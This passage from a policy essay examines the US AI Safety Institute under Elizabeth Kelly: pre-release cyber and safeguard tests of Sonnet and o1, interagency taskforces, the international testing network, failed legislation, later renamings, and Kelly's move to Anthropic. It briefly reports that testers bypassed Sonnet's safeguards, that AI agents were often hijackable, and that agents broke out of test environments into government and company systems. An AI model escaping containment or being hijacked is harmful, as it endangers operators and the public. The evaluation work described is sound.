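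That calculation slightly understates the evidence for o1, because all the models attempted the same challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, and four that the best comparison model did not. If the two models were equally good and each of those four differences were a coin toss, o1 would still come out ahead on all four one time in sixteen. This is some evidence that o1 was better, but not strong evidence. Three of the four were cryptography puzzles that no other model solved, and o1 solved one of those in only one attempt out of ten. It was probably better at such puzzles, but the British tests, in which Sonnet did better at apprentice level, give no reason to think o1 was a better hacker in general.

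A larger gap would not have measured the danger directly either. Public challenges can turn up in a model's training data, which is why the UK institute wrote 32 of its 47 challenges itself. None of the models solved any American challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and neither institute tested whether a model could trick people into giving away access. But the institutes spent far less on each task than a person would cost, so an attacker with more time and money might get more out of the same model.

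The institutes also found that people could usually get round the tested version of Sonnet's safeguards, as earlier research had found with other systems. In January 2025 the US institute, since renamed CAISI, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that outsiders could often hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. A 2026 Federal Register notice on the security of such agents cited this research.

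Sonnet and o1 are two years old, and developers have since released far more capable models, so these scores are not a sound basis for judging current ones.

### The National Security Memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

On 24 October 2024 the U.S. government gave the institute a much longer list of tasks, in a National Security Memorandum on AI that Biden signed. It made the institute the main point of contact between the government and AI developers for voluntary testing, and told it to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified tests. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. Where appropriate they were also to cover privacy, discrimination and free expression. Locascio (2024), in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, set out the main tasks for NIST's advisory committee five days later. Several came with deadlines:

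- By late April 2025, try to test at least two frontier models before release, issue detailed guidance for developers, and develop or recommend ways to measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding.
- By late May 2025, help the energy and homeland security departments plan secret tests for chemical and biological threats.
- By late July 2025, and every year after that, report to the president on what the tests had found, whether the models needed further protections, and how good the testing methods were.

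If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on recommendations, which the developer could ignore. The target of testing two models was also "subject to private sector cooperation".

Strictly, only the o1 test counted towards that target, because Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The published o1 tests did not cover chemical weapons, which were also on the list. Kelly left in February 2025, before any of these deadlines.

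The memorandum also limited the institute's role in the testing that best fitted Kelly's argument about secret knowledge. It gave classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA) and testing for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. The institute was to coordinate this work, and the other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

On 20 November 2024, Kelly's institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health as the first members. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and ten national laboratories joined through their departments. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and attack models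 to find their weaknesses. Their work was to cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

The taskforce continued after Kelly left and the institute was renamed. NIST reported in May 2026 that the taskforce included more than ten agencies, and the DeepLearning.AI article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described it as the group that would test new models for CAISI. But NIST's page about the taskforce lists no published tests or methods, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked. The lack of publications does not show that it did nothing, since some of its work is probably secret.

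The o1 test shows more clearly what other agencies contributed. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the models' attempts at the cyber challenges and commented on how realistic the challenges were, while experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. This supports Kelly's claim that the institute could bring the government's knowledge together. But the American scores all came from public sets of questions and tasks, which a well-funded university could have run on the day of release. NIST's summary contains those scores but not the specialists' opinions, so the early access was the most distinctive part of the American tests that the public could see.

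### Do short, voluntary tests make anyone safer?

The Center for AI Policy pointed out that limited time and resources had constrained the Sonnet evaluation, and that users would probably find more ways round the safeguards. The institutes did not dispute this and called their findings preliminary. The UK institute said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had. Limited time is a good reason to distrust a clean result, but it is a much weaker reason to give up testing, because a short test can still find problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

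The Center for AI Policy also asked why nothing had followed from the result. It argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall and its successors a long delay. NIST had anticipated part of this objection, noting that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, that people disagree about which requests are harmful, and that the results alone could not determine the model's risks. These points are fair, but NIST's summary describes no change that Anthropic made in response. The institute had also set no pass mark, so nobody could say whether Sonnet had failed. The critics still wanted Congress to authorise the institute formally and let it continue.

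Kelly's method also depended on the companies' consent. Within seven months of her appointment, the institute had agreements with two companies, and it published unwelcome findings about one of them. Reich thought the companies gained enough from outside testing to keep cooperating. In September 2026, however, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, covered reports that the two companies would not give the UK institute their new models to test. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) then relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain and had now withdrawn the request. A company's consent may therefore not be enough if its own government objects. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade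 Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal right to test models, and of a power to stop dangerous development, among the gaps in British policy.

A law could give an institute access to models, but it would not by itself produce better tests, and it might make companies less open about problems the testers had not found. Voluntary access was a reasonable way to begin in 2024, when the US institute had a small staff and the science of testing was immature. But it is a poor basis for a system that has to work when a company has the most to lose from a bad result.

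Reich's worry that people would treat the tests as a stamp of approval was also justified. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and repeated the warning for o1. But Kelly had told the Washington AI Network that the institute's work would help create public trust that AI systems were "safe, secure, and trustworthy". A buyer who heard that could easily mistake a published test for approval.

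Publication at least let outsiders check the methods and see the limits. By contrast, the 2026 federal testing framework is available only to participating companies, according to TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

Checking a model shortly before release is too late to prevent accidents during development, and this problem has become more serious since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The Commons committee noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

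## Making the institute last: partners abroad, Congress, and what followed her departure

Kelly said she was building "an enduring capacity" and called the science of AI safety "fundamentally bipartisan". In 2024 the institute existed only because the Biden administration wanted it, and a presidential election was due that November. Foreign partners who expected to work with the institute and a law establishing it could have made it harder to abolish. It gained the partners, but Congress did not pass such a law.

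### The international network

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. Some, including Canada, had only just announced plans for one. The network opened in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

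Kelly told CSIS that the network should "bring the nerds together." Leaders and ministers had made promises at the summits, and she wanted technical staff to work out how to keep them. She also wanted to avoid duplicating work, because the world spent far less on AI safety than on AI development. Canadian researchers were strong on reducing risks and Singapore's on detecting synthetic content, while Britain gave away its testing software, Inspect.

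Allen asked whether Kelly had a model in mind for the network, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. She did not choose one, but she had talked to people who ran such organisations and concluded that the network should be decentralised and nimble. This suited an institute without legal powers, since a loose network needs no treaty and little money. But its members have very few obligations to each other, so it could do little to protect any of them from a change of government at home.

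Her other aim was compatible standards. Some members, such as the EU's AI Office, enforce laws, while the American institute only gave advice. Allen imagined the EU demanding a safety score of ten and the United States accepting a five. Companies could accept that difference if both governments measured the score the same way. Otherwise, they would need separate tests and compliance staff for each market.

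Kelly described the network as a place for "trusted allies and partners", which left out China, although China had signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023. The case for inviting China is that its companies build some of the world's most capable models, and the harm from an accident or a weapon involving one of them would not stay within its borders. Raimondo said in September 2024 that every country should be able to agree on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. The case against is that good tests for dangerous capabilities can reveal how to produce them, and that governments which distrust each other will not speak openly about weaknesses in their own models.

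Both arguments have some force, but for different kinds of work. China could join talks on general test methods without seeing anything secret, while tests involving weapons are hard to share even among allies. In practice, the American centre has studied Chinese models from outside, too late to influence their release. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, which was possible because the developer had published the model's weights.

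### The pilot test of Llama 3.1

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model to see whether they could get the same results. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so they did not need a company's permission. Technical staff met every week in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept and says that two of the three public tests were probably too easy for current models.

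All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some SQuAD2.0 questions have no answer in the text, and a model that invents an answer loses marks. The SQuAD2.0 score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the model's answer that is correct and recall (*R*) is the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
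|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, percentage correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first GSM8K result was 6.5 points below the American one, far more than chance could explain. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to extract the final answer. After they fixed these differences, the results nearly matched. The best argument for the network to come out of the exercise is probably that Singapore, working alone, might have reported 89.9 percent and never noticed the problem.

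The gap on SQuAD2.0 had another cause. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent more time refining their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic ones. None of the three was wrong, since basic instructions show what a casual user would get and refined ones come closer to showing what the model can do. But if a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. Allen was therefore right to worry about incompatible scores, even among three friendly institutes using the same questions. The network suggested that, before they start, testers agree on their methods and on how to report negative results.

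The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples the testers gave it were all in English, which may have made the gap look larger. Members with native speakers could write better examples, which was a practical reason for having Kenya in the network.

The exercise was a useful trial of the joint testing process, but it did not measure whether Llama was dangerous.

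The network still exists, now as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, and Britain's role as coordinator, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that members had refocused on the science behind evaluation. They have since met in Seoul to continue work on shared good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The American centre has also continued to run joint exercises with the British one. Kelly's technical programme has thus continued, though with less of the American leadership she had hoped for.

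### The attempt to pass a law

The Future of AI Innovation Act came closest to giving Kelly's institute a permanent legal basis. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in April 2024 with one more senator from each party. The bill would have written the institute into law as a developer of voluntary standards and tests, with no power to regulate. It would also have used the national laboratories for testing, offered prizes for solving hard technical problems, and promoted common standards with allied countries.

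The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, the same day Kelly spoke at CSIS. In September the House Science Committee approved a similar bill from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had earlier asked for more money for the institute. His version dropped "safety" from the name, calling the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. OpenAI endorsed the Senate bill, and in October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to act before the end of the year.

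The resistance came mainly from Republicans who saw federal AI safety work as part of Biden's agenda. In its 2024 platform, their party promised to repeal his executive order, which it said hindered innovation. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, had argued that the internet flourished because Washington left it largely alone and that AI needed the same treatment. Supporters could reply that the bill only authorised voluntary work, but Cruz's side feared that voluntary standards would become the basis for compulsory ones. That fear had some basis, since Reich and Kelly both expected lawmakers to use the institute's measurements.

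Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The committees had shown that a government testing body could win votes from both parties. But too few members cared enough to make time for it, and the election had made Biden's projects less attractive to Republicans.

Later proposals did not always build on the institute. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced models, but their bill gave the job to the Department of Energy rather than to the body Kelly had built. The bill suggests that concern about dangerous AI was bipartisan.

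### Revocation, departure and a new name

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That removed the basis for the reporting requirement but did not close the institute, which the order had never mentioned. The institute's lack of a legal basis, usually a weakness, helped it survive the revocation, but it also let the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reshape the institute without asking Congress.

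Kelly left in early February, when nobody outside the administration knew what it planned. A few days later Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Kelly had expected the network's work to feed into that summit, but the press reported that the American delegation included none of the institute's staff.

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had issued no regulations, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. Under his plan, the centre would keep most of the institute's testing work, including the focus on weapons and cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed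 that focus and praised the administration for seeing that innovation and security "must go hand in hand", a position close to Kelly's. It asked Congress to give the centre enough money and authority.

In the autumn of 2026, the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump began a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the campaign. The centre's mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is otherwise close to the one from June 2025.

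| Area | The institute under Kelly | CAISSI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Voluntary, on safety and misuse | Voluntary, on security |
| Privacy and discrimination | In its remit where appropriate | Absent from the mission |
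| Other agencies | Led a taskforce on national security tests | Still coordinates tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign models | No published tests | Studies rivals' models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Compatible standards among allies | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seeks American dominance of standards |

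The most technical part of Kelly's programme was therefore the part that survived. Republicans and Democrats could agree that the government should know whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but they disagreed about fairness, foreign regulation and the word "safety". Her claim that the science was bipartisan is right about those national security tests, but she had described safety more broadly.

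### More agreements, less independence

The centre's work grew in the first half of 2026. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's priorities as spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. The centre also agreed with the General Services Administration to evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy. Kelly had suggested in 2024 that the government could use its purchasing this way.

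In May 2026 the centre, whose name no longer included "safety" after the administration changed it, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. These agreements brought it closer to covering all the leading developers than it had been under Kelly.

A month later Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026) calls the order slimmed down in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* and stresses that the review is voluntary. The White House finished the framework for these tests in August, a few weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. The administration has not published it, according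 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Kelly had held the post for a year, but two later directors left much sooner. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head.

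The White House has also taken more control. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, in the spring Lutnick had invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior staff members to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

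Two anonymous former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Critics feared that politicians might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

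The critics' worry is the more serious one because the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. Influence is of little use to the public if nobody outside the government can check the findings. The centre can evidently still publish methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon. But buyers and voters cannot learn from a method how a particular model performed.

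Private auditors may now take over some of the checking. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards. Auditors can add staff that the centre lacks, but having companies pay their own auditors brings back the problem of self-assessment.

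Kelly's "enduring capacity" has lasted in that the government still tests frontier models, and more companies take part than in her time. But it has not become an independent institution with stable leadership, a secure budget and backing in law.

### Kelly at Anthropic

Kelly joined Anthropic in the spring of 2025, a few months after leaving the government. Her job there is to spread the use of AI rather than examine its dangers, as her institute did. She runs a team called Beneficial Deployments, which tries to bring AI to work with a large public benefit. Anthropic lists four areas: global health, life sciences, education, and economic mobility, meaning help for workers and businesses as AI changes the economy. The life sciences work aims to improve the detection and treatment of rare diseases and those that harm the most people.

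At the institute, Kelly had said that trust leads to adoption. She returned to this theme at Anthropic in a commentary for Fortune, arguing that the company's work with nonprofits, which often serve vulnerable people, teaches it lessons about privacy, trust and responsible use that it can apply everywhere (Kelly, 2025). This partly reverses her earlier argument, since careful adoption here teaches a company how to earn trust. The new argument is plausible, though she was also promoting her employer's programme.

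The move raises a question about conflicts of interest, because the institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic and tested one of its models. Critics of the "revolving door" between government and business say that an official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently, and that the company may later benefit from the official's contacts and inside knowledge. Anthropic's hiring also became a political issue in 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of trying to shape regulation in its own favour and complained that several of Biden's AI officials had gone to work there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics" and that the company agreed with the administration on many points.

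Federal law allows these moves but restricts them. Officials must step aside from matters that affect a company while they negotiate a job with it. After leaving government, they may never represent the company to the government on a specific agreement or contract they personally worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year. These rules address contacts better than they address the first objection, because they can't stop officials from hoping for a job while still in office.

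There is no public evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic or discussed a job with it while she was director. The most relevant evidence from her tenure suggests she did not favour the company, since the institute published its unwelcome findings about the safeguards on Anthropic's model and offered OpenAI the same kind of agreement. Her new team's stated work is also not closely related to government testing. But outsiders cannot see what the institute and Anthropic said to each other before the results were published.

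Defenders of such moves also say that a testing body needs people who know the industry, and that they will not join if they can never go back. Allen made a related point at CSIS, noting that Kelly's researchers could have earned far more in the private sector. One of them, Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. This is a good argument for letting engineers move freely, but it is weaker for a director, who negotiates with the companies and decides what to publish about them. A longer waiting period for directors alone would deter few recruits and remove much of the suspicion.
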